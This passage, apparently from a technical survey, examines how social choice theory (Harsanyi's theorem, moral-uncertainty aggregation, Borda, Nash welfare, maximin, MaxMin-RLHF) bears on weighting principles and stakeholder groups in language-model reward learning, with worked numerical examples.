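Incommensurability also limits what we can infer from Pareto. Hedden and Muñoz show that we get cycles if we count an option as better whenever it is better in one respect and not worse in any other. In a version of their example, no one can rank a life as a professor against a life as a journalist, even if one improves slightly.

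| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Journalist | Slightly better professor's life | Professor |
| Bob | Professor | Journalist | Slightly better professor's life |
| Carol | Slightly better professor's life | Professor | Journalist |

Option 1 is better than option 2 for Carol and not worse for anyone else. Likewise, option 2 is better than option 3 for Ann, and option 3 is better than option 1 for Bob. If Pareto is justified because nobody can object, then all three steps are justified, even though they form a cycle. This is one reason Hedden and Muñoz prefer their own defence of Pareto. For a developer, this means that if a judge model can't compare two answers on kindness, the training code shouldn't record a tie.

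Even if A and C are incommensurable, someone still has to decide which of them training should make more probable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would restrict learned rewards to narrow tasks and to contexts in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They want a general assistant to follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. That changes the question from how to weigh principles to how people reach agreement, where the axioms for persons apply more naturally.

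### Principles that stand for people

Much of the case for the axioms returns if each principle represents some people's interests. Helpfulness might represent the interests of the user, and harmlessness those of bystanders whom an answer could endanger. If the user cares only about helpfulness and the bystanders only about harmlessness, none of them has a reason to prefer the matched policy to the split one. A designer who insists on the matched policy is then imposing a preference that no affected person shares.

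The separateness of persons also becomes relevant, because a bystander who gets hurt receives none of the user's benefit. Keeney allows for this by giving each affected group its own utility function and having the decision maker combine the groups' utilities. He says that fairness and equity are important in combining them.

Even anonymity makes sense if it applies to people rather than principles. Suppose that a point of helpfulness gives one user 1 unit of welfare, and a point of harmlessness gives each of four bystanders half a unit. Counting all five people equally gives harmlessness twice the weight of helpfulness, so C wins with 12, against 11.5 for B and 11 for A. Listing harmlessness twice gave the same totals, but here the extra weight reflects how much the answer affects the four bystanders.

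This is the strongest argument for applying Harsanyi's theorem to principles, but few principles match a group of people so neatly. The parent who asks about medicines wants both a useful answer and a safe child, so both scores matter to the same household. Each person's utility may depend on how the scores combine. For example, if every user's utility is the geometric mean of the two scores, all users prefer the matched policy, and Pareto for persons supports the designer's choice.

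The scores are also poor measures of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against treating judgements about a particular norm as overall preferences. An annotator who gives an answer 9 out of 10 for honesty hasn't said how much honesty she would give up for a clearer explanation.

Some principles may not represent anyone's interests. A strict rule of honesty forbids a comforting lie even if everyone affected, fully informed about the policy, would welcome the lie. Someone who follows the rule in that case values honesty for its own sake, which Harsanyi's premises for persons don't allow.

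A developer who regards principles as stand-ins for people can directly estimate how each group values whole answers, including any interaction between helpfulness and harmlessness. Applying the theorem to those utilities gives a weighted sum over groups of people rather than over principles, and the reward can still be a nonlinear function of the principles.

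## Moral theories treated as voters

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have gone furthest in applying the welfare axioms to things other than people. They ask how a person should act without knowing which moral theory is true. They put moral theories in the place of citizens and weight each theory by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it.

### Theories and principles

A moral theory such as utilitarianism ranks every option, all things considered, though its ranking may be wrong. A principle covers only one consideration, so knowing that one answer is more honest than another doesn't settle which is better overall.

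At most one of several rival theories can be true, but helpfulness and harmlessness can also both matter. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, allow a "theory" to stand for a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Someone can be 70% sure of the answer, but a developer who gives harmlessness 30% of the weight isn't 30% sure that harm matters.

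Uncertainty about which principle matters can produce the same scores as certainty that several do. Suppose Ann is equally unsure whether only helpfulness matters or only harmlessness does, and her expected values for responses A, B and C are 5, 4.25 and 4. Bob is certain that both matter equally, and his average scores are the same as hers. Ann's weights are her degrees of belief, so the weight on harmlessness would rise to 100% if she became convinced that only harmlessness matters. Bob's weights don't reflect uncertainty, so they need a different justification.

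### Riedener's theorem

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for theories about how good outcomes are. In one of his examples, Raphael has a pill that could relieve either Martha's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain, and he is unsure whether animals matter as much as people. A lottery in this setting gives a probability to each pair of a theory and an outcome. The theorem has three premises:

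1. Each theory's ranking of lotteries over outcomes satisfies the VNM axioms.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries over theory-outcome pairs satisfies them too.
3. A Pareto condition holds for lotteries with the same credences. If two are equally good on every theory with some credence, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on every such theory and better on at least one, it is better overall.

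The result follows in two steps. By the second premise, there is a number u(i, x) for each outcome x under each theory i, and the overall ranking follows the expected value of these numbers. Now consider only lotteries in which theory i is certain to be true. By the third premise, the overall ranking must agree with theory i about them. Two VNM utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in unit and zero point, so u(i, x) = sᵢGᵢ(x) + tᵢ, where Gᵢ is theory i's own value function and sᵢ is positive. With credences p₁ to pₙ, an option that leads to x therefore has the value

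p₁s₁G₁(x) + … + pₙsₙGₙ(x),

plus a constant that is the same for every option.

A credence of 0.2 and a scale factor of 10 have the same effect here as a credence of 0.4 and a factor of 5, so the result, like Harsanyi's theorem, does not determine the exchange rates. Riedener fixes them by defining two differences in value, on two theories, as equal if they count equally in the overall ranking after adjusting for credence. The scale factors then disappear, and the sum is the expected value across theories.

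The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that this assumes what it should prove. Riedener replies that the definition excludes only the possibility that a theory has constant extra weight beyond its credence, and that the rest of the result follows from the axioms. The reply seems logically right, but it gives Raphael little help, because he has to judge how the headache and the donkey's pain trade off under uncertainty before he can work out how the two theories compare.

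The overall ranking can separate credence from scale only if it also covers lotteries with different credences. For example, it must compare relieving the donkey if animals certainly matter with relieving it if they certainly don't. Nobody faces that choice, but Riedener thinks the comparison still makes sense. Developers who are certain that every principle matters have no such lotteries to compare, so they cannot separate a principle's weight from the unit of its score.

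The premises exclude several rival rules, including My Favourite Theory, which follows whichever theory has the highest credence. Suppose a theory with 60% credence ranks two options equally and a theory with 40% credence ranks the first higher. The Pareto condition makes the first option better, but My Favourite Theory treats them as equal.

The second premise rules out caution about value across theories. In Riedener's example, two theories have equal credence. Outcome x is worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, while outcome y is worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. A cautious rule might average the square roots of an option's expected values on the two theories. This rule gives x about 2.8, y about 2.7, and a coin toss between them about 3.9. Ranking the toss above both outcomes violates independence. Nash welfare of expected scores failed in the same way.

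### Objections to the premises

The Pareto condition is easier to accept for theories than for people. In an example from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, Antonio and Leonore either get 20 units of good each or face a coin toss that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The toss gives each person a higher expectation, 20.5, so the condition favors it, but an egalitarian may prefer the equal outcome. Riedener finds no plausible counterpart to this objection in the case of theories. That seems right, because nobody is treated unfairly when an option does well on one theory and badly on another.

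Additivity is also easier to accept for moral theories. A designer can prefer the matched policy to the split one because usefulness and safety complement each other, but the values of rival theories can't complement each other because the theories are never true together.

Riedener considers completeness the most problematic axiom. If one theory values only beauty and another values only well-being, someone might be unable to rank a gain in beauty on the first against a gain in well-being on the second. He therefore also proves a version of the theorem without completeness.

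Another problem is that the theorem covers only theories that satisfy the axioms. Someone certain of a theory that violates the axioms should presumably follow it, and their overall ranking would then violate the axioms too. Riedener concludes that doubt about whether the axioms are true of value is enough to make them false as general rules for acting under uncertainty.

### Putting theories on one scale

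Many philosophers doubt that the values different moral theories assign can be compared. John Broome gives the example of total utilitarianism, which measures well-being, and average utilitarianism, which measures well-being per person. He says that averaging their values would be like averaging a distance and a speed.

One response is to let each person decide how values compare across moral theories. Riedener objects that someone could then decide, on a whim, that pleasure would be worth 113.27 times as much if beauty also had value, and nobody could call this a mistake.

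Others set the scale by a formula, such as Ted Lockhart's range normalisation over the available options, or variance normalisation. Riedener objects that such formulas ignore what the theories are about. Suppose a developer is unsure whether only helpfulness matters or helpfulness and harmlessness matter equally. Responses A, B and C score 9, 5.5 and 4 on the first theory and 10, 8.5 and 8 on the second. A point of helpfulness should presumably count the same on both, since the only doubt is about harmlessness. But equalising the variance over these three responses makes it count about 2.5 times as much on the second theory.

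Christian Tarsney has suggested that there are facts about such cases, such as that pleasure has the same value whether or not beauty has any. This fits the example, but, as Tarsney acknowledges, it works only for theories that share some content. Jacob Ross looked instead to attitudes, such as how disappointed one should be about a bad choice if a given theory is true.

### Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism

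MacAskill and colleagues extend expected value to moral theories. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. If the amounts of choiceworthiness that different theories assign can be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by the decision-maker's credence in it.

They support this rule with a case about chimpanzees. The first option is permissible if chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and extremely wrong if it does. The second option is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. With equal credence in both views, the third option seems best even though it is certainly wrong, and no rule that follows a single theory would choose it. If "permissible" is 0, "slightly wrong" is −1 and "extremely wrong" is −10, the expected values of the three options are −5, −5 and −1.

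Their other main argument is that moral uncertainty resembles ordinary uncertainty. Sophie doesn't know whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether she is uncertain about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken. Since expected utility is the standard rule for factual uncertainty, they conclude that it should be the default for moral uncertainty too.

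The rule can let an improbable theory dominate, a problem known as fanaticism. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory on which option X is better than Y by 10 units, and 1% in a theory on which Y is better by 2,000. The first theory adds 9.9 units for X and the second adds 20 for Y, so the rule favours Y. If the second theory's stakes were 2 billion, a credence of one in a million would be enough. The VNM axioms rule out infinite differences in value but not large finite ones.

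The stakes are often more modest. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the global poor. They estimate that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. They suggest that wrongly keeping the money is at least ten times as serious a mistake as needlessly giving it away, but perhaps less than a hundred times as serious. Someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should then give, while someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

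### Voting methods

When theories don't share a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues treat them as voters, giving each votes in proportion to its credence. The voting method depends on how much information the theories provide. If each theory measures differences in choiceworthiness on its own scale, they use variance voting, which normalises each theory's variance before taking the weighted average. In the example of X and Y, this makes both gaps equal, so X wins by 99 to 1. Normalising prevents fanaticism but discards any real difference in stakes. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that their full account can produce intransitive rankings from one choice to the next.

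Some theories only rank options. For Kant, as they read him, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule. With three options, it gives two points to a theory's first choice, one to its second and none to its third, and weights those points by the credence in that theory. They describe a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects deadly riots if she acquits him.

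| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Common-sense | 34% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deontological | 31% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.70 | **1.34** | 0.96 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, since she has slightly more credence in the utilitarian theory than in any other. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. A retrial would also win a majority vote against either alternative, so Condorcet methods, which always choose such an option, select it too.

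MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods because these can violate a condition they call updating consistency. If a theory and the overall ranking both place option A above option B, then raising the credence in that theory, and lowering the credences in the others proportionally, should not move B above A in the overall ranking. The Borda rule and the weighted sum both meet this condition.

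The Borda rule has its own serious weakness, because its result depends on how finely one divides the options. Suppose a theory with 60% credence ranks response A above C, and one with 40% ranks C above A, so A wins. Now add a slightly clumsier version of C that both theories rank just below it. A gets 1.2 points and C gets 1.4, so C wins. Language models produce many near-copies of an answer, so this would be a constant problem in training.

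Tarsney (2019), in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice*, doubts that MacAskill's proposed remedy of measuring how much of the space of options each option occupies would work. He sees no natural measure that would keep irrelevant facts from affecting the result. He also objects that the Borda rule treats a difference of one rank as a fixed amount of value, although the theories provide no amounts. He prefers a method based on pairwise comparisons. Elsewhere he argues that a theory that only sorts options into permissible and impermissible differs importantly from one that ranks them, whereas MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to use the Borda rule for both.

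A morally uncertain person may also have to combine a theory that measures value with one that only ranks options, just as a constitution can combine principles that use different types of scale.

### Bargaining among theories

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace voting with Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the theories' utility gains over a disagreement point. Each gain is raised to the power of the credence in that theory. Changing the units of a theory's utilities doesn't affect how the product ranks options, so a theory can't dominate just because it assigns enormous stakes.

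In the example of X and Y, suppose that failure to agree would leave each theory with its worst option. If the choice can be random, with probability q of choosing Y, the rule maximises (1 − q)^0.99 × q^0.01. The maximum is at q = 0.01, so Y has a 1% chance of being chosen, whether the second theory's stakes are 2,000 or 2 billion.

Stakes matter again if the bargain covers several decisions. Suppose two theories have equal credence and disagree about two decisions. The first theory has 10 units at stake in one decision and 1 in the other, and the second theory has the reverse. Bargaining over each decision separately leads to two coin tosses, which give each theory an expected 5.5. A single bargain over both lets each theory decide the one where it has more at stake, so each gets 10. The recommended action therefore depends on which decisions the bargain includes, as well as on the disagreement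 point.

### Moral uncertainty in reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested two of these ideas in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can harm one person to save several. They gave each theory its own reward function and did not assume that rewards were comparable across theories.

Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a separate learner that casts votes from a budget proportional to the theory's credence and adapts to the other learners. The name refers to the equilibrium between the learners, not to the product of scores. Nash voting was insensitive to stakes and could miss compromises. In a single decision, for example, a learner gains nothing by saving votes, so a theory with 51% of the budget can win even if it has very little at stake.

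Their second method, a form of variance voting, handled both problems better, but options that the agent would never choose could affect its decisions by changing the variance. The demonstrations used a few simple theories and don't show how either method would work in a language model.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats moral uncertainty as a problem of social welfare aggregation. It defines fanaticism as a formal property of aggregation rules and proposes two rules that avoid it. One discards the most extreme values before averaging, and the other chooses the option with the highest median value.

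A median avoids fanaticism, but it can ignore a large chance of doing something gravely wrong. Suppose a theory with 51% credence assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y, while a theory with 49% credence assigns −100 to X and 0 to Y. The median favours X despite the 49% chance that choosing it is gravely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar case against My Favourite Theory. The median also requires ranking values from different theories together, which relies on the intertheoretic comparisons that sceptics reject.

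### Applying the results to principles

The case for expected choiceworthiness doesn't justify a weighted sum of principles. It rests on treating credences as probabilities, and a developer who is sure that honesty and harmlessness both matter has no probabilities to use as weights.

The case for limiting fanaticism is also weaker for principles than for moral theories. When an improbable theory assigns an option a huge value, that value is suspect because the theory is probably false. But if a response would help someone make a nerve agent, its harmlessness score should be low enough to outweigh any gain in helpfulness, and capping the score would hide a real harm. A cap makes more sense if the developer suspects that the reward model's scores are too extreme.

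Updating consistency carries over to principles. If a developer raises the weight on harmlessness, a response should not fall below a less harmless one that it previously outranked. The problems of units and irrelevant options also carry over.

The theory of moral uncertainty applies most directly to doubt about the aggregation rule. The arithmetic and geometric means each rank whole responses, so a developer can have credence in both. Both means give 4 to a response that scores (4, 4), which suggests a common scale. On that scale, the values for A, B and C are 5, 4.25 and 4 under the arithmetic mean, and 3, 4.06 and 4 under the geometric mean. B has the highest expected value once credence in the geometric mean exceeds about 41%. If the developer replaced the geometric mean with the plain product, which gives values of 9, 16.5 and 16, B would have the highest expected value at a credence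 of just over 9%, only because the product's numbers are larger.

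## Weights for stakeholder groups

Groups that disagree about principles can all have a legitimate say in how a system behaves, even though rival moral theories can't all be true. A developer who serves several groups has to combine scores into a utility for each group, then combine those utilities into one ranking for everybody.

### Averaging the groups' weights

Suppose an open group gives helpfulness 80% of the weight and harmlessness 20%, while a cautious group does the reverse. The table shows each group's utilities for the three responses about medicines, and three ways to combine those utilities.

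| Response | Open group | Cautious group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 2.6 | **10** | **19.24** | 2.6 |
| B | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

With sums at both levels, the groups drop out of the formula. Let h and s be a response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If group g gives helpfulness the weight w_g, its utility is w_g h + (1 − w_g)s. If society gives group g the weight a_g, and these weights add up to one, society's total is

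(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …)h + (a₁(1 − w₁) + a₂(1 − w₂) + …)s.

Society's weight on each principle is therefore the average of the groups' weights. With two equal groups the average is 50%, so the sums in the table are the same as when we added the principle scores directly.

Harsanyi's theorem supports a sum over stakeholder groups better than a sum over principles, because people, unlike principles, have preferences between lotteries. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) both cite the theorem as a reason to add up users' utilities.

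An average of 50% could also come from a population in which everyone weights the principles equally. In that population, each person's utilities are 5, 4.25 and 4, so maximin selects A, whereas it selects C with the open and cautious groups. The sum gives the same result for both populations.

Nash welfare across groups also differs from Nash welfare across principles, which selected B. Multiplying the two groups' utilities gives

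(0.8h + 0.2s)(0.2h + 0.8s) = 0.16h² + 0.68hs + 0.16s².

No set of weights turns this into a weighted sum of the scores, but because of the squared terms, a score of 0 on one principle no longer makes the product 0. A response that scores (10, 0) has a product of 0 across principles, but it gives the groups utilities of 8 and 2, for a product of 16. In this example, A stays ahead of B until each group puts more than about 85% of its weight on its favoured principle.

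The groups' weights do average out, as before, when groups and society use the same power mean. If each group's utility is a weighted geometric mean with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, multiplying the two utilities gives h^0.8 s^0.2 × h^0.2 s^0.8 = hs, and B wins again. For any other p, society adds up the groups' utilities raised to the power p, and each of these terms is a weighted sum of the scores raised to the power p.

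Real groups may not share a p. Xiong and Singh let each group have its own weights, its own p and a minimum level that would satisfy it. One of their methods searches for a policy that satisfies every group, or comes as close as possible. Suppose the open group requires an expected utility of 4.5 and the cautious group requires 3.7. A policy that gives A between 15% and 21% of the time, and C otherwise, satisfies both. If the open group required 5, the policy would have to give A at least 29% of the time, and the cautious group would get less than 3.7. Xiong and Singh's other method minimises a weighted total of the groups' squared distances from their requirements, and can give extra priority to the group furthest from its requirement.

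They also propose estimating each group's weights by asking its members on which principle two responses differ most. A principle gets more weight if members name it more often than its scores would predict.

### Group size and minorities

If every person counts equally, a group's weight in the sum is its share of the population. Nash welfare can use the same shares as exponents. The table shows which response wins as the open group's share changes.

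| Rule | C wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Below 29% | Never | Above 29% |
| Nash welfare | Below 37% | 37% to 43% | Above 43% |
| Maximin | At any share, if both groups exist | Never | Never |

Under the sum, A can win even when only 30% of people are open, although people often criticize the sum for sacrificing minorities. Each open person gains 3.4 from choosing A over C, while each cautious person loses 1.4. Nash welfare requires a larger open group because it depends on percentage changes, and the cautious group loses 35%. Under maximin, C wins if there is even one cautious person among a million open ones.

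The minority's success under the sum depends on how we scaled the utilities. Making each group's weights add up to one gives the open group more at stake, even though it seems neutral. Range normalisation over A, B and C would remove that difference, and the larger group's preferred option would then always win.

### Merging and splitting groups

A developer usually has some freedom to decide what counts as a group. In the next table, every group has equal weight, whatever its size, and only the way the developer divides the population varies. Each cell shows the winner and the values for A, B and C.

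| Groups | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, cautious | A (10, 8.5, 8) | A (19.2, 17.5, 16) | C (2.6, 3.5, 4) |
| Open, and two identical cautious groups | A (12.6, 12, 12) | C (50.0, 61.3, 64) | C (2.6, 3.5, 4) |
| One merged group with average utilities | A (5, 4.25, 4) | A (5, 4.25, 4) | A (5, 4.25, 4) |

Splitting the cautious group changes the product's choice, and adding a third cautious group would change the sum's choice too. Weighting groups by population prevents both changes. Maximin isn't affected by the split, but merging the cautious group with the other group hides the cautious people's low utility for A. For maximin, the boundaries between groups matter more than their sizes.

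Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, study a condition on merging groups called extended Pareto. If two groups with no members in common both rank one lottery at least as high as another, the merged group must do so too, and it must strictly prefer that lottery if either group does. They assume that every group, whatever its size, has VNM preferences, that everyone agrees on the ranking of at least one pair of lotteries, and that people's utilities vary enough. These assumptions and extended Pareto together imply that each group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and that the ratio between any two people's weights is the same in every group that includes both.

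Harsanyi's theorem doesn't imply this. If we apply it separately to each group, Ann might count twice as much as Bob when they are the only two members, but half as much as him once Carol joins.

Extended Pareto rules this out for a geometric reason. If we rescale all utilities so that the lottery everyone agrees is worse has a value of 0 and the better one has a value of 1, extended Pareto requires a merged group's utility to lie on the line between the utilities of the two groups that merged. We can picture the utilities of Ann, Bob and Carol as the corners of a triangle. The utility of all three together must lie on the line from each person's corner to the point for the other two. These three lines meet at one point only if the weights within the pairs are consistent. For example, if Ann counts twice as much as Bob and Bob counts three times as much as Carol, Ann must count six times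 as much as Carol.

The result requires at least three principles. When every group values a weighted sum of the same two principles, all the rescaled utilities lie on one line, so the triangle in the proof is flat and the proof fails.

Extended Pareto alone doesn't exclude Nash welfare. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities of a group's members, so a merged group's score is the product of the two groups' scores, and if both groups rank A above B, the merged group does too. Nash welfare of expected utilities conflicts with the result only because a group that uses it doesn't have VNM preferences. Maximin fails the strict part of extended Pareto, just as it fails strict Pareto.

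### The rule hidden in pooled comparisons

Ordinary reward learning doesn't deliberately use any of these rules. Developers pool the annotators' comparisons and fit one Bradley-Terry model to them. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that the resulting scores rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is how often a random annotator would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

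1. Fitting adjusts a response's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, a higher score would fit the data better.
2. The predicted average win rate rises with the score. So a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

Suppose that 55% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats a randomly chosen alternative 55% of the time, B 72.5% and C 22.5%. B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics say can give bland answers an advantage.

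A small change in data processing can change the winner. Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The model then ranks responses by how many pairwise comparisons they win, which is known as Copeland's rule, and A comes first. A can also win under the original method if the pool of responses contains ten slightly different versions of A, because B is then compared with A more often and with C less often.

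Pooling also discards information that the other rules need. If the open and cautious groups are the same size and annotators always choose the response they prefer, every comparison splits evenly. The data look as if everyone had tossed coins, so the groups' utilities can't be recovered from them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which one party values three options at 1, ½ and 0 and the other at 0, ½ and 1. Nash welfare and maximin both select the middle option, but a model fitted to the pooled comparisons can't identify it as a compromise.

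The weights in pooled data depend on who supplies the comparisons. A group that provides 80% of the labels gets 80% of the weight, even if it makes up only half of the users. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare rule to decide whose feedback to collect, based on how well the data cover each type of user. Covering a group well doesn't guarantee it a good outcome, because the developer still has to choose a welfare rule for the policy.

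### Exaggerated preferences

Groups that know how a developer will combine their preferences may have a reason to misreport them. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the cautious group claims to care only about harmlessness. Its reported utilities for A, B and C become 1, 3 and 4. The sum still selects A, which scores 8.4, while B and C each score 8. But the products are 7.4, 15 and 16, so Nash welfare selects C, and the cautious group's true utility rises from 2.6 to 4. The same lie would also succeed under the sum if the open group were only 45% of the population.

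If groups can report any utilities they like, the sum has a worse problem, because a group that multiplies its numbers by ten gets ten times the influence. Under Nash welfare, such multiplication doesn't change which option is chosen. Under maximin, groups gain by appearing badly off. For example, the open group could get A by claiming that B and C are worth only 1 to it.

Under Nash welfare and maximin, a single person with a welfare of 0 can also outweigh everyone else. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses the sum partly for this reason, since its privacy guarantees limit how much any one person's data can change the result.

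Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof methods, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One such method lets people vote on each choice between two responses. A vote records only which response someone prefers, so voters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. A special case picks one person at random for each choice and follows their preference.

Standard reward learning provably has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as following a randomly chosen annotator, provided that the training prompts resemble the prompts the model receives in use. If annotators also never make random errors, nobody can gain by misreporting. This result covers a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. Reinforcement learning often concentrates on the highest-scoring response instead, so the result doesn't automatically apply to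 the final model.

A method that ignores exaggeration also ignores real differences in intensity. Suppose 90 people prefer A to C by 0.1 each and ten people prefer C to A by 10 each. Always choosing C produces more total welfare than always choosing A, 100 to 9, but following a random person's preference selects A 90% of the time, which produces less welfare on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare this method can lose in the worst case. In the four sets of human choices they studied, however, it lost only a limited share.

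### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought maximin across groups to language-model training. They first compare the policy that would be best for each group with the policy that a single pooled reward produces. They then prove a lower bound on each group's loss under the pooled policy, which they call an impossibility result. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks.

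The word "impossibility" is misleading, because any single policy disappoints at least one group when the groups have different favourites. The open group wants A and the cautious group wants C, so maximin can't satisfy both either. The theorem gives a reason to worry about small groups in pooled data, but not a reason to prefer maximin to a sum of separately learned group utilities.

Their method has two stages. The first finds the groups:

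1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

The second stage trains the language model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to raise that reward. As with maximin across principles, this requires reward levels that are comparable across groups, which pairwise comparisons can't provide.

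In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward led to positive but long reviews, while the new method led to reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

Another experiment used GPT-4 to simulate groups with different tastes. When the groups supplied equal numbers of annotators, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group had ten times as many annotators, accuracy was 72% for the majority but 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

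Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters for three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
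| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than the single reward trained on unbalanced data, and no worse for the majority. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairer comparison. There the gains are 1 to 8 points, and with only 50 test prompts, much of that could be noise. The baselines also didn't include a sum of the separately learned group rewards, so the improvement may come from keeping the groups apart in the data, with maximin itself contributing little.

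### Guarantees for different welfare rules

Zhong and colleagues treat learning the groups' preferences and choosing a welfare rule as separate problems. They assume the developer knows which party (a person or a stakeholder group) made each comparison. Their algorithm estimates a reward function for each party, along with a range of other reward functions that fit the data almost as well. It then picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable reward functions in those ranges. This stops the algorithm from favouring a response that looks good only because few people have judged it.

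With high probability, the welfare lost through limited data is at most a constant times

C √((r² + dr² ln(d)/M + ln(M/δ)) / n).

Here M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each. The reward functions use d features of a response, but the parties differ along only r underlying dimensions. C measures how well the data cover the best policy, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the comparisons from each party halves the bound. Adding parties can also lower the bound, because all parties' comparisons help estimate the same r dimensions.

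The same bound holds for the sum, Nash welfare and maximin, so by this measure none of the three needs more data than the others. Mandal and Gan found that the loss for Nash welfare can grow exponentially with the number of agents, but they used the plain product, whereas Zhong and colleagues use the geometric mean and add a constant to every reward that keeps it well above zero.

That constant sets the zero point for Nash welfare, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which policy is best. For example, when the open group is 40% of the population, Nash welfare selects B, but if we add 10 to every utility, it selects A, as the sum does.

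They tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. Methods that pooled the comparisons still fell well short after 3,000 comparisons per party, even when every party had equal weight. The Nash policy also did better than pooling on the sum and on maximin. In this simulation, knowing who held which preferences improved the result on all three measures, though the clusters were designed to disagree.

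Zhong and colleagues also cover parties with cyclic preferences, which no utility function fits. They average the parties' preferences over each pair of responses and look for a randomized policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. If three parties' preferences form a symmetrical cycle over responses A, B and C, that policy chooses each response a third of the time. All of these guarantees assume honest reports, and Zhong and colleagues note that later work found their welfare-based procedure isn't strategyproof.

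### Limits on harm to groups

A developer can compromise between the sum and maximin by maximising total welfare subject to a floor for each person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, so each person's welfare is a linear function of the average features of the policy's responses. They prove that the best policy under such floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight.

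Suppose a policy can mix A and C, and the two groups are equal in size. If it gives A with probability t, the open group expects 4 + 3.4t and the cautious group expects 4 − 1.4t. The total is 8 + 2t, so without a floor the policy always gives A.

| Floor for the cautious group | How often the policy gives A | Expected utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 or lower | 100% | 7.4 and 2.6 | 10 |
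| 3.3 | 50% | 5.7 and 3.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 and 4 | 8 |

The highest possible floor gives the maximin result. Between 2.6 and 4, raising the floor by one point reduces total welfare by about 1.43 points. The cautious group receives the same amount as extra weight, so it counts 2.43 times as much as the open group. Averaging the groups' weights for the two principles in that ratio gives helpfulness 37.5% and harmlessness 62.5%, the weights at which A and C tie. As with other mixtures, the weights alone don't determine how often to give A, so the developer has to enforce the floor directly.

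This approach makes the trade-off easier to discuss than an abstract parameter such as p. People can argue about whether a group should ever fall below some baseline, and what that protection is worth. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors, including the welfare each person would get from a model that chose at random, or a limit on the fraction of their best possible outcome that anyone can lose. The same method works with floors for groups, but a group's total can stay above its floor while some members are seriously harmed.

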